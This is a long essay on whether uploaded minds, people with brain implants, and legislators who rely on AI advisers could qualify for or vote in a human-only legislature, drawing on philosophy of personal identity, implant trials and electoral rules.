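In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of this model driving a virtual fly, which walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reports that the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. Engineers had trained separate controllers to imitate a fly's walk, and the brain model steered them through a handful of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands to a real fly's body. The virtual fly's vision had little effect on its behaviour, and the simulation largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

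Carboncopies and an essay called *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* both disputed the claim. Mineault reached the same conclusion in September, after hobbyists had connected fly connectomes to a series of video games. Eon's own list of omissions is probably the best evidence against the claim, since the company had an incentive to keep it short.

Those omissions would matter in a legislature. A brain learns by changing its connections, an ability known as plasticity. An upload without plasticity might remember her life up to the scan but form no lasting memories afterwards. She could vote on a bill, but a debate could change her mind only for as long as she remembered it.

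Work on mammals is much less advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain. The program used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so a legislator running at that speed would experience a four-year term as about twelve days.

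Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would have a human brain's architecture but no birth certificate, former address or earlier voter registration to claim as its own. The usual arguments for admitting uploads would not apply to it, because they concern emulations of a particular person, which would be harder to make and come later.

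### What an upload keeps

If someone did manage to upload a particular voter, the case for admitting her to the chamber would begin with the memories, character and intentions she had kept. She would remember, for example, a local factory closing and which candidate had promised to save it. Her friends would recognise her temper, and she would still intend to keep her promises, including any she had made to constituents.

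There might be separate legal reasons to treat her as the same person. Bostrom and Shulman note that people already bear responsibility for what their earlier selves did. If the police could arrest the upload for a fraud committed before the scan, and the bank could pursue her for a mortgage taken out before it, the state would find it awkward to deny at an election that she is the same person.

The case against seating an uploaded legislator rests mostly on what other people could do to her. They could copy her, which is the original worry about digital voters, or edit her opinions. They could also pause her for thirty years and restart her the week before an election, with views thirty years out of date. Courts in many places can presume that someone missing for seven years is dead, but a paused upload is not missing, and her family may know exactly where she is stored. Someone could also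 run her so fast that she experienced centuries of preparation time before each debate.

Even an upload who was never paused or copied might stay on the electoral roll forever. As older humans die, younger voters replace them. A roll of uploads would only grow, and its oldest members could keep voting for the political settlement they liked when they were young.

Rules about hardware, such as a ban on unlicensed copying or a fixed running speed, could meet most of these objections. A maximum number of years on the roll would deal with immortality, though it would be hard to defend unless it applied to long-lived humans too. No such rule would give her bodily needs, so she would still have no place in a chamber meant to protect people who have them. For a chamber with another purpose, the case for excluding her rests entirely on doubts about whether the rules would work.

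### Whether she is the same person

An emulation that is just like the original person may still not be that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people would call that travel. In a second version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive, and he can talk to his replica by radio. It then seems obvious that the man on Mars is someone else, although he has the same memories as the replica in the first version.

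Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity matter in survival, and that identity does not. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. One person can be related in this way to two successors. They cannot both be identical to her, because they are two people and she was one, but Parfit thought that having two successors was about as good as ordinary survival.

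Parfit's view may comfort someone about to be scanned, but it is less useful to an electoral clerk, who must record yes or no on whether an emulation is still the same person. Parfit thought that question could be empty, meaning that someone could know every fact about the case and have nothing further to discover. An electoral register must also have one entry per person, and he thought this one-to-one feature of identity unimportant. Shulman and Bostrom leave the matter open too, saying it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

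David Chalmers compared three methods of uploading in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain. In non-destructive uploading, the original person survives. In gradual uploading, small devices take over the brain's functions one part at a time. If the original survives, the upload seems to be someone else. It is hard to see how killing the original would make the upload her, so this argument also counts against destructive uploading. Gradual uploading suggests instead that a person can become an upload, because each small replacement seems to leave the same person in place, and the process ends with a complete upload. Chalmers was reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and less sure about the other methods.

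In a survey that David Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2020, just over half of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is death, while just over a quarter favoured survival. The question did not cover whether the emulation would be human or should have a vote. Ladak and Caviola found that the general public doubted whether emulations would feel very much, which suggests that an uploaded candidate would at first struggle to win votes.

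Existing legal proposals offer limited help. Hubbard suggests treating a digital copy somewhat like the original's child, which would let a court avoid deciding whether the two are the same person. The upload would be a new person with no claim to the original's place on the electoral register. She might have to wait to vote, as children do, even if she remembered forty years of elections.

### Gradual replacement and the moment of death

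A cautious legislature might let an upload take over her original's registration once the original has died. This would let people keep their political standing after a destructive scan and prevent the two from voting in the same election, but officials would need to know when the original died.

Gradual replacement makes it very hard to say whether the original person has died. Chalmers imagines replacing one per cent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job, so that no neurons remain after a hundred months. The patient keeps going to work throughout, and her heart never stops. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980 that most American states have adopted in some form, counts people as dead after the irreversible end of either their circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Her circulation continues, so she would be dead only if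 her brain had stopped functioning. That depends on whether brain functions must be carried out by neurons or can also be carried out by the circuits that replaced them.

If a court tied her death to the loss of her neurons, she would die in the hundredth month, and nobody around her would notice. It could instead pick the halfway point, but then one routine appointment would legally end her life, while the appointments just before and after it would have no legal effect. The remaining option is to hold that she never died. She would then keep her vote as a fully digital mind, while a neighbour who underwent a destructive scan in a single afternoon would need a death certificate and a transfer, even though the two might be equally faithful copies running on identical machines.

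The legislature also cannot easily admit gradual uploads and exclude the rest. A surgeon could replace one per cent of a patient's brain each day, or each second, and at some speed the procedure becomes hard to distinguish from a scan that takes an afternoon. Small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time, so the patient need not be the same person at the end. But the clerk would still have no date on which she stopped qualifying.

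A death-based rule would also be hard to apply if the devices record what they replace. A hospital could use the records to start a second upload, and there would then be two claimants even though no one had died.

A transfer rule would avoid some of this trouble. Each person would have one entry in the register and could transfer it to an upload whenever she chose, whether or not her body was still alive. Officials would need proof of the transfer, but they would not have to decide what counts as death. The drawback is that a living woman who had transferred her entry would lose her vote in the human chamber, even though she still ate, aged and fell ill.

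### Eleven claimants

Copying makes these disagreements matter for voting. Suppose a living voter, Joan, makes an upload, which then makes nine copies of itself. There would then be eleven claimants, Joan and ten digital minds who remember being her. Uploading Joan while she is alive would require a scanner that nobody yet knows how to build, because today's methods of mapping a whole brain work only on dead tissue.

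A legislature could distribute votes among the members of a lineage in at least five ways. Under the last rule in the table, they share one vote until they have lived separate lives for eighteen years, after which each gets her own.

| Rule | Total votes while Joan lives | Total votes after Joan dies |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 11 | 10 |
| Biological original only | 1 | 0 |
| One shared vote per lineage | 1 | 1 |
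| One vote divided by eleven | 1, in equal shares | 10/11, or 1 if the uploads divide her share |
| New votes after divergence | 1 at first, then 11 | 1 at first, then 10 |

Giving each instance a vote would reproduce the problem the chamber was meant to solve. When Joan dies, the lineage loses one vote, which the uploads could replace that evening by making another copy.

Restricting the vote to the biological original is easy to administer while Joan is alive, because she votes and the ten uploads do not. When she dies, the lineage has no votes, even if the first upload has spent years helping to run her business and raise her grandchildren. The rule also fails after gradual replacement, when no biological original may remain even though nobody has died.

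Under a shared vote, the lineage gains nothing by copying, but Joan could lose control of her vote. If the eleven decide by majority, ten uploads who agree with one another can outvote her every time. She would have given software control of a human's vote by making a single upload, which then made the other copies itself. Requiring unanimity would protect her from that, but any one upload could then stop her from voting at all. After her death, the ten uploads might split five against five, so they would need a way to break ties.

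Dividing one vote among Joan and her ten uploads lets them vote differently. If seven of the eleven support party A and four support party B, A receives seven elevenths of a vote and B receives four elevenths. Under a shared vote with majority rule, A would receive the whole vote. Joan controls her own fraction, but it shrinks whenever an upload makes another copy. If someone stole one upload and made 989 more copies, Joan's share would fall from an eleventh to a thousandth.

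Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version that would protect her better. They write that if humans could duplicate themselves, whoever created the duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. Taken literally, this means that when Joan makes one upload, each of them has half a vote. If the upload then makes nine copies, it divides its half among the ten digital instances, and each gets a twentieth. Joan keeps her half however many copies the upload makes. If she had made all ten uploads herself, she and each upload would have an eleventh.

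The method needs reliable records of who was copied from whom, and a rule for what happens to Joan's half of the vote when she dies. If her half passes to the uploads, their combined power doubles, which gives them a reason to want her dead. If it lapses, an upload made five minutes before her death might have half a vote permanently, while one made from her preserved brain five minutes after it could claim a whole vote. A legislature might let an original leave her share to one named upload, though that would preserve her political power for as long as the upload kept running.

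The rule of new votes after divergence recognizes that copies lead separate lives. An upload who has spent eighteen years as a nurse in another city is no longer very much like Joan, and the argument that they are really one voter is much weaker. But waiting only delays the effect of mass copying. Someone who made a thousand copies today would have a thousand new voters in eighteen years, far more than parents could add by having children.

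The law would also have to define "eighteen years". An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through them in less than a week. A calendar test would prevent that, but it would count eighteen years in storage as independent life. Measuring psychological difference looks more direct, and Parfit's idea of connectedness is a starting point. He counted connectedness as strong when at least half the usual number of direct links held from one day to the next, but nobody has a method for counting the links. An owner could also give a thousand copies different jobs, friends and memories while keeping their political loyalties the same, so that they would pass as separate individuals but vote the same way.

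If uploads may vote for human seats, sharing the vote down the line of copying seems the best of these arrangements. It keeps the total at one vote and prevents an upload from diluting Joan's influence by copying itself. But half of that vote still goes to a program. Only the rule restricting votes to the biological original keeps software out of the electorate, but it takes the vote from everyone who has uploaded completely.

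### Who takes the seat

Joan can have half a vote, but she cannot easily have half a seat. A legislature therefore needs a separate rule for candidates.

If each instance may stand, the eleven could run in eleven districts. If they all won, voters across the country would have eleven representatives with the same education and, at least at first, the same blind spots. A rule limiting candidacy to biological originals would let only Joan stand. If she died in office, there would be a by-election, even if the uploads said they knew her plans for the rest of her term.

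If the whole lineage shares one vote, it should probably share one seat, but somebody must decide which instance occupies it. The eleven could choose one of their number, as a party might fill a vacancy, but this would be unfair to voters who had met one instance and liked her answers. It would be better to name an instance on the ballot and forbid substitutions, though enforcing the ban would require a way to tell her from the other ten, who have the same voice and childhood memories.

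Fractional votes have no sensible equivalent for seats. The eleven claimants could take turns serving about 133 days each of a four-year term, but then nobody would serve long enough to answer for a bill from beginning to end. A lottery would give each an equal chance of being the only one allowed to stand. Or any of them could stand, as long as no more than one held a seat at a time. That last rule would also work if copies gained their own votes after eighteen years. The legislature could then decide separately whether they had become different enough to sit together.

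A seat limit would not stop the winner from regularly consulting the other ten. This is not necessarily sinister, since human legislators consult spouses and old friends, but unlike those confidants, her ten advisers could all be running on someone else's hardware.

### Proving that nobody has altered her

An elected upload, unlike most human members, would face the question of whether someone had rewritten her values since polling day. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people with access to a digital mind could directly reprogram its goals. If someone had edited an upload to favour low taxes, she would probably regard an attempt to restore her old opinions as an attack on her convictions, so even her sincere testimony would prove very little.

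Her friends might notice a crude change, but they would be less likely to notice a small one, such as slightly more patience with one industry's lobbyists. An expert couldn't simply look for the altered opinion in her program either. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring a brain's function from its structure is an unsolved problem, even with a complete wiring diagram. An examiner comparing two saved versions of her might find millions of changed connections without knowing which ones affected her views on pensions.

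There may also be no trustworthy version to compare her with. The fly model depended on a constant that its makers adjusted until the results looked right. A human emulation would have vastly more constants to set, and some might affect how cautious, trusting or irritable she was, so engineers could change her character without meaning to. The best check would be to compare her with the original brain, but a destructive scan leaves only recordings made beforehand.

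A digital seal could show that a stored file had not changed since the election, but it would not certify a working legislator, who changes whenever she learns something. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a later modification and approve or veto it. A copy of Joan saved on election day could be run each year to read the current Joan's voting record and object if she saw signs of tampering.

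Parfit gives a human example of such an arrangement, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give away the estates he expects to inherit. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to refuse even if he begs her when he is older. The nobleman may have been right to distrust his future self, but a legislator is supposed to learn from evidence, and her saved version would not have heard the evidence she has heard since it was saved. A veto could therefore block honest changes of mind as well as edits.

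An independent inspector could look for edits more directly. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector with full access to a private computer, which would report any crime it found and then discard its memories of everything else. But everyone would have to trust the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that when software enforces treaties, a less capable party may fail to detect hidden vulnerabilities introduced by a more capable one. Humans would be the less capable party if they were checking an inspector they could not have designed.

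Some ways of manipulating an emulation would leave no edit in its program to find. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to discover its psychological weaknesses, then use the results against every other copy. A lobbyist with a stolen copy of Joan could try ten thousand versions of an argument, resetting her each time, until one persuaded her. He could then use that version on the elected Joan, and even the most complete log of her program would show an ordinary conversation.

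Human members can be manipulated too. Drugs, head injuries and clever advisers can change their views, and parliaments do not ask them to prove that this has not happened. Bostrom and Shulman expect that technology will also be able to control human motivation quite precisely, which may narrow the difference between humans and emulations. At present, though, nobody can restore a human legislator to an earlier state and try again to manipulate them.

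The strongest proof an upload could offer that nobody had edited her since polling day would be a replay. If her program were fully deterministic, so that the same starting state and inputs always produced the same result, auditors could run the sealed file from polling day on a complete record of everything she had seen and heard since. Any difference between the result and the sitting member would reveal an edit. But the replay would create a second Joan, who had lived through the whole term and believed she was the member, and the auditors would have to decide whether to switch her off.

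## Augmented humans and the problem of drawing a threshold

Augmented humans will probably stand for election long before uploads do, because surgeons already put electrodes in people's brains. So far these devices restore lost abilities or treat illness, and few people would want to bar their users from a human seat. Harder cases would arise if devices began to do a legislator's thinking.

### What implants do now

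A brain–computer interface records brain activity, which software turns into words or commands. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven using his older methods.

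When he tries to speak, the software estimates which speech sounds he intends, and language models then choose the most likely words. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences correct without changes, corrected another 13 per cent, and judged 26 per cent mostly correct. A legislator could hold a conversation this way but would want to check an amendment before tabling it.

Companies are running trials too. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink, Musk's implant company, says it has worked with more than 30 participants and has American regulators' permission for a later-stage trial. The implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech, and a planned study of vision. Its rival Paradromics says its first long-term participant, a woman with motor neuron disease,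 has used an implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* reports that the company plans to enrol ten patients.

Brain implants do not yet outperform a healthy body. A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives the record speed for communicating through an implant as 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation.

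Other implants send current into the nervous system and can change someone's mood. Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, can relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) reports that no regulator had approved it for depression by July 2025. The paper cites an analysis in which half of 275 severely depressed patients were long-term responders, though all three authors report financial ties to device makers. In a trial of 26 patients covered by HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025), half responded and 35 per cent went into remission. Those results come from a phase in which patients knew they were receiving the treatment, so expectation may explain part of the improvement.

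A larger trial enrolled 493 people to test a stimulator that sits in the chest and acts on a nerve in the neck. ScienceAlert's *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Improves Severe Depression by 70%, Major US Trial Finds* (2026) reports that about 69 per cent of the 214 people whose devices were on from the start had improved meaningfully on at least one measure after a year.

None of these devices reasons or stores memories for its user. Paradromics says its platform will one day power "direct AI interaction", and Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, quotes a Neuralink director who called the augmentation of healthy people "an obvious result", but these are ambitions. A device that stored a member's memories of her meetings, or read a bill and gave her an opinion on it, is still speculative.

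### A hundred small upgrades

Suppose such devices arrive, and a member has a hundred upgrades, each of which moves another one per cent of her thinking to a machine. She is human before the first upgrade, and no single upgrade seems enough to make her something else. So she is still human after the hundredth, when her neurons are alive and healthy but do almost none of her thinking. She still has her whole brain, unlike someone who becomes an upload as surgeons gradually replace her neurons.

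This is the same paradox as the heap of sand, and philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that even vague words have exact boundaries, so one of the upgrades does make her non-human, but nobody can know which. Others think there is a middle stretch in which she is neither clearly human nor clearly non-human. An election official could not use either theory to set a threshold.

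Laws often draw lines through gradual changes. People don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, but a voting age of eighteen works well enough, and an arbitrary line may be better than none. A voting age works partly because everyone agrees on how to measure age, whereas legislators would have to agree on what to measure before they could set a threshold for augmentation.

### One device, three measurements

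Suppose a member called Ruth has a brain weighing 1,400 grams and an implant weighing 28 grams, or 2 per cent as much. The implant estimates the effects of tax changes by simulating every household in the country, which takes so much calculation that it performs 99 per cent of the computation that it and her brain do together. When her doctor switches it off, she can still do 85 of the 100 tasks in a test of legislative work. She can read bills, question witnesses and bargain with colleagues, but she has to wait for the treasury's forecasts, as other members do.

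A legislature that wanted to limit augmentation could measure the device's share of her in at least three ways.

| Measure | Result for Ruth | Eligible under a 50 per cent limit? | Eligible under a 10 per cent limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device's mass compared with the brain's | 2 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Device's share of combined computation | 99 per cent | No | No |
| Abilities lost when the device is off | 15 per cent | Yes | No |

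Mass is the easiest to check but has little to do with thinking. A manufacturer could make the implant lighter without changing what it does, or move the processor to a data centre and leave only a radio in Ruth's head. The man with ALS shows the opposite problem. His electrodes are tiny, but the four computers that interpret their signals sit on a cart beside him, and his device would outweigh his brain if the rule counted the cart.

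Computation seems a more relevant measure, but nobody knows how much of it a brain does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated from the brain's known mechanisms that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match its abilities. Suppose Ruth's implant performs 9.9 × 10^16. If her brain performs 10^15, the implant's share is 99 per cent. If her brain performs 10^17, the share is just under half, so a revised estimate could make her eligible under the 50 per cent limit. The measure also treats all computation as equally important, so simulating millions of households would count for far more than deciding whether the poorest ones deserve a tax cut, because it takes more operations.

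Switching the device off tests what Ruth can do alone. The man with ALS would do much worse than Ruth on this test because he would lose his best means of communicating with the examiner. The test also wouldn't detect a device that changes what someone decides without changing what they can do. Ruth might read a bill well without her implant and still vote differently whenever it was on.

A drafter could combine the measures but would then have to decide how much each one counted, which depends on the chamber's purpose. If the chamber exists to protect biological needs, none of the three matters much, since Ruth eats and ages whatever her implant is doing. If it exists to give lawmaking a human point of view, the device's effect on her outlook is important, but none of the three is a measure of that.

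### Whether a phone would count too

Ruth could also ask why anyone wants to measure her implant when her colleagues' phones already store their appointments and do their sums. She would find some support in "The Extended Mind" (1998), where Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body.

Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their principle is that if something would count as part of a person's thinking inside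 the head, it should also count outside it. They count Otto's notebook, though not every reference book, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the skull is a poor place to draw a line. An augmented candidate could argue that a chip holding her diary is no worse than a phone holding her opponent's. Her opponent could accept the comparison and conclude that both of them are partly machine, but if the chamber excluded everyone with a phone, few people would be eligible. Blodgett-Ford lists an "extended mind" among the enhancements that might lead other people to deny that someone is human. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, Otto's notebook already gave him one.

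Many philosophers reject the argument. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a tool does not become part of someone's thinking just because they use it constantly. They add that marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree on what they mean. Robert Rupert points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, learning one thing can make it harder to remember something similar learned later, but an old address in Otto's notebook does not interfere with a new one.

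These objections might show that phones are not part of the mind, but they would also exclude many implants. If a memory chip stored addresses the way a phone does, putting it under the scalp would not make it more like human memory. A chip that worked just as neurons do might count as part of the mind, but then it would be hard to argue that it had made its user less human.

The better reasons to treat implants differently from phones concern how easily a member can notice and question a device's influence, or remove the device. A phone's advice reaches her through her eyes and ears, so she can notice it and doubt it. Colleagues can see her looking at the screen, and the chamber can make her leave the phone at the door. An implant might change her mood or bring a fact to mind before she knew it had done anything. But an earpiece that advised her all day would raise many of the same worries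 without surgery, as would reliance on any outside AI adviser.

### Four possible rules

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities restricts where a legislature may draw the threshold. Article 29 protects the right of disabled people to stand for election and "to effectively hold office", and asks states to facilitate the use of "assistive and new technologies where appropriate". The words "where appropriate" leave some room for limits, but a state that has joined the convention would struggle to defend a rule that made a paralysed member give up either his seat or the technology he needs to speak.

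The simplest rule sets no limit on augmentation for anyone born human who still has a living human body. It raises no difficulty under Article 29, and officials would never have to examine anyone's implant. It also keeps the main protection against copying, because nobody can quickly duplicate Ruth. Its weakness is that a supplier could give many members the same device. If 200 members had the same software and it shaped their opinions, one program could determine 200 votes, even though every member was born human.

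A fixed limit would prevent that in extreme cases, and candidates would know in advance whether they qualified. But the legislature would have to choose one of the disputed measures, and the limit would soon be out of date. A ceiling on computation that seemed generous when Parliament passed it might exclude people with ordinary hearing implants thirty years later. The rule would also affect disabled people most, because they are the main users of brain implants today. An exemption for medical devices would help, but officials would then have to decide what counts as medical. An implant that gives a 75-year-old the memory she had at 40 might be treatment if she has dementia, but it looks more like enhancement if her memory has merely aged normally.

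A rule could instead restrict only devices that shape judgment, so the man with ALS could keep his speech system and a member with a robotic arm could keep the arm. This comes closest to addressing the worry that something other than the member is deciding how she votes. The boundary is still unclear, because a speech decoder that chooses between likely words already affects what its user appears to think, even if he can correct it.

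Mood implants are harder to classify. Figee and colleagues describe a study of 34 patients in which stimulation relieved low mood and hopelessness before it relieved anxiety or improved sleep. A member who has stopped feeling hopeless may well vote differently on a long-term investment, so the device has affected her judgment. An antidepressant might do the same, and no one suggests expelling members who take one. Excluding her would penalise her for treating an illness. In *Bujdosó v Hungary* (2013), the committee that monitors the convention found that Hungary had violated Article 29 by denying the vote to people under guardianship, and it objected even to case-by-case assessments of their capacity. The case concerned voting, but a candidate whose implant treated a mental illness would surely cite it.

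A better version would depend on whether a device supplies or favours particular political conclusions. A stimulator that lifts depression does not supply anyone with a position on a pension bill. Ruth's household simulator would need closer inspection. It might only calculate, or its designers might have built in an assumption that tax cuts always create jobs.

The legislature might also check eligibility only once, at the election, and let members keep their seats whatever devices they acquired later. A member who had a stroke halfway through her term could then get a speech implant without risking a by-election. The legislature would still need one of the other rules to decide which devices to allow at the election, and candidates would have a reason to delay surgery until afterward. It could require members to declare new devices promptly and protect only medical ones until the next election,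 though this would bring back the argument about what counts as medical.

### Members who cannot keep up

Generous rules for augmented members could put unaugmented ones at a disadvantage. Suppose a 900-page bill arrives in the morning, and members with reading implants finish it by lunchtime and call a vote for three o'clock. The other members may still vote, but they have not had time to read the bill.

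Blodgett-Ford describes a similar danger for ordinary voters. If most people could cast a ballot through a neural implant, officials might neglect other ways of voting. If most people had cognitive enhancements, ballot questions might become longer and more complicated, and the printed summary might disappear because enhanced voters could look it up in their heads. Unenhanced people would keep the right to vote but lose much of the practical ability to use it. The evidence is mainly historical, such as the literacy tests in Southern states, but current voting arrangements also fail many disabled people.

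The paper also predicts discrimination against enhanced people. It distinguishes moderate enhancements, which leave someone "still human" in other people's eyes, from extreme ones, which do not. The engineer Steve Mann, who wore a camera system attached to his skull, reported that restaurant staff in Paris tried to pull it off his head. A threshold based on other people's reactions could exclude someone with alarming metal plates but admit someone whose invisible chip did most of her thinking.

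Blodgett-Ford would drop the requirement to be human. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bases government on the will of "the people", which Blodgett-Ford would change to "all beings", meaning anything alive or conscious. Enhanced and unenhanced people would both help design the voting system, because a right handed down by others would not be legitimate. This proposal avoids the threshold problem, but it is incompatible with a human-only chamber and would presumably give votes to conscious digital minds. The warning about unenhanced people still applies to a human-only chamber, since a rule can protect humans as a group while leaving the slower ones with little influence.

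Of the four rules, having no limit would protect unaugmented members least. A low fixed limit would protect them best, but would also exclude people who need powerful devices. A rule about judgment would probably allow reading and memory implants, which may be the devices that put other members at a disadvantage. A check at the election would do little if members could upgrade straight afterwards.

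Changes to procedure might help more than any of these. The chamber could require two weeks between publishing a bill and voting on it, a summary that an unaugmented person could read, and enough speaking time for every member. At present these protections would mainly help members with implants, because someone who speaks at 56 words a minute needs the extra time, but if devices improved, unaugmented members would need it instead.

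### Who controls the device

A legislator with an implant, unlike one who owns a notebook, may depend for years on a company that can alter the software, charge for support or go bankrupt. The speech system in the ALS study needs constant adjustment because brain signals drift over time. Its software retrained itself in the background while the man was using it, and researchers also replaced the main decoder with a better one.

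Suppliers can make such changes for many people at once. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink is using more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings to improve its software. In one experiment, it transferred a model from one participant to another and kept 99 per cent of the model's internal settings fixed. The model still outperformed the second participant's existing software. The participant who tried a new control mode said it "felt effortless". Effortless control is welcome when moving a cursor, because the user would notice if the cursor went the wrong way. It would be less reassuring in a device that ranked arguments or suggested conclusions, because the user might not notice a small shift.

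There may also be few suppliers to choose from. A 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, found 15 studies of implants that record from inside the brain's outer layer, covering 29 cases, and one company had supplied the electrodes for all of them. If half a chamber relied on one supplier, that company would have unusual influence over any bill to regulate it.

A supplier can also do harm by going out of business or ending support for its implants. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants after running into financial trouble, leaving hundreds of blind people with devices it would no longer repair. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself, but doctors removed it after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering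 with Otto's notebook might sometimes be as serious as interfering with Otto. A legislator with an implant could lose some of the abilities she was elected for if its supplier stopped supporting it.

Blodgett-Ford notes that American election law lets a voter who needs assistance because of a disability choose almost anyone to help, but not her employer, her union or their agents. A chamber could similarly bar a member's supplier from having a financial interest in the bills she votes on, although a large technology company has an interest in most bills. The chamber could also forbid updates without the member's consent, or freeze the software for her term. A complete freeze would be a mistake for a speech decoder, which would become less accurate as her brain signals drifted, but it would make more sense for any component that gave advice.

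International guidance supports at least the requirement of consent. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding and says that it treats people's control over their own minds and bodies as part of freedom of thought. Under the Recommendation, people should be free to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and states should not let anyone use it for social control or to enforce conformity, including conformity based on political opinions. States should also set common cybersecurity standards for the data it collects.

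Under the Recommendation, states should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use enhancements, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A chamber in which nobody could follow a debate without an implant would put such pressure on members who lacked one, even if its rules never mentioned implants. The state would then be responsible for protecting those members.

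Mental privacy is harder to reconcile with eligibility rules. The Recommendation calls for strict protection of neural data and of other information that could reveal mental states, such as eye movements. Anyone collecting or sharing such data should need explicit consent or a basis in law. A legislature could pass a law requiring members to have their implants inspected, and candidates could agree to it. But their consent is not entirely free if refusing would bar them from the seat.

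An inspector's records could reveal a member's private thoughts and conversations. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, says its implant can detect words whether the participant tries to say them, imagines saying them or merely hears them. A log from a member's implant might therefore include a rude remark that she decided not to make and everything a constituent told her in confidence. The man in the ALS study can turn on a "privacy mode" that stops the system from recording. A legislator should probably have one too, but then an inspector could not rule out that her supplier had influenced her while recording was off.

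## How much a legislator depends on an AI adviser, and how to measure it

A legislator with no implant can ask a chatbot how to vote and follow its answer instead of her own judgment. Eligibility rules about birth, biology or implanted devices would not prevent this, so an all-human chamber could still vote as a program recommends.

A legislator can use AI without obeying it. Suppose a member called Helen is working on a bill that changes how the state pays hospitals. She might ask a chatbot how many hospitals lost money last year, and check the answer. Once she has decided her position, she might let it draft her speech. She might paste in the sixty amendments other members have proposed and ask which five deserve her attention. Or she might ask it how to vote and follow its recommendation.

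When Helen has a chatbot look up facts or draft a speech, she usually still makes the decision herself, although a wrong figure could change her vote and she may come to believe an argument she first read in the draft. Asking for a shortlist gives the chatbot more influence than it seems to, because she can choose freely among five amendments and never learn what the other fifty-five would have done. Asking how to vote is the clearest route to deference, which means voting as an adviser recommends because the adviser recommends it. But if Helen had already decided to vote that way, she is agreeing with the chatbot rather than deferring to it.

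### What politicians do now

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said that he often used tools such as ChatGPT. Danh's *AI in government?* (2025) reports that Kristersson wanted a "second opinion" on policy, and would ask what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. He did not say that he followed the advice. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* describes the criticism of his remarks and his spokesperson's assurance that he did not use sensitive information.

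British cases mostly involve correspondence. PoliticsHome reported that the Labour MP Mark Sewards had launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, and had to add safeguards after PoliticsHome journalists got odd replies from it. Another Labour MP, Mike Reader, made the news when a former parliamentary staffer photographed his screen on a train. Reader wrote in PoliticsHome that he had been using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent, and did not apologise for it.

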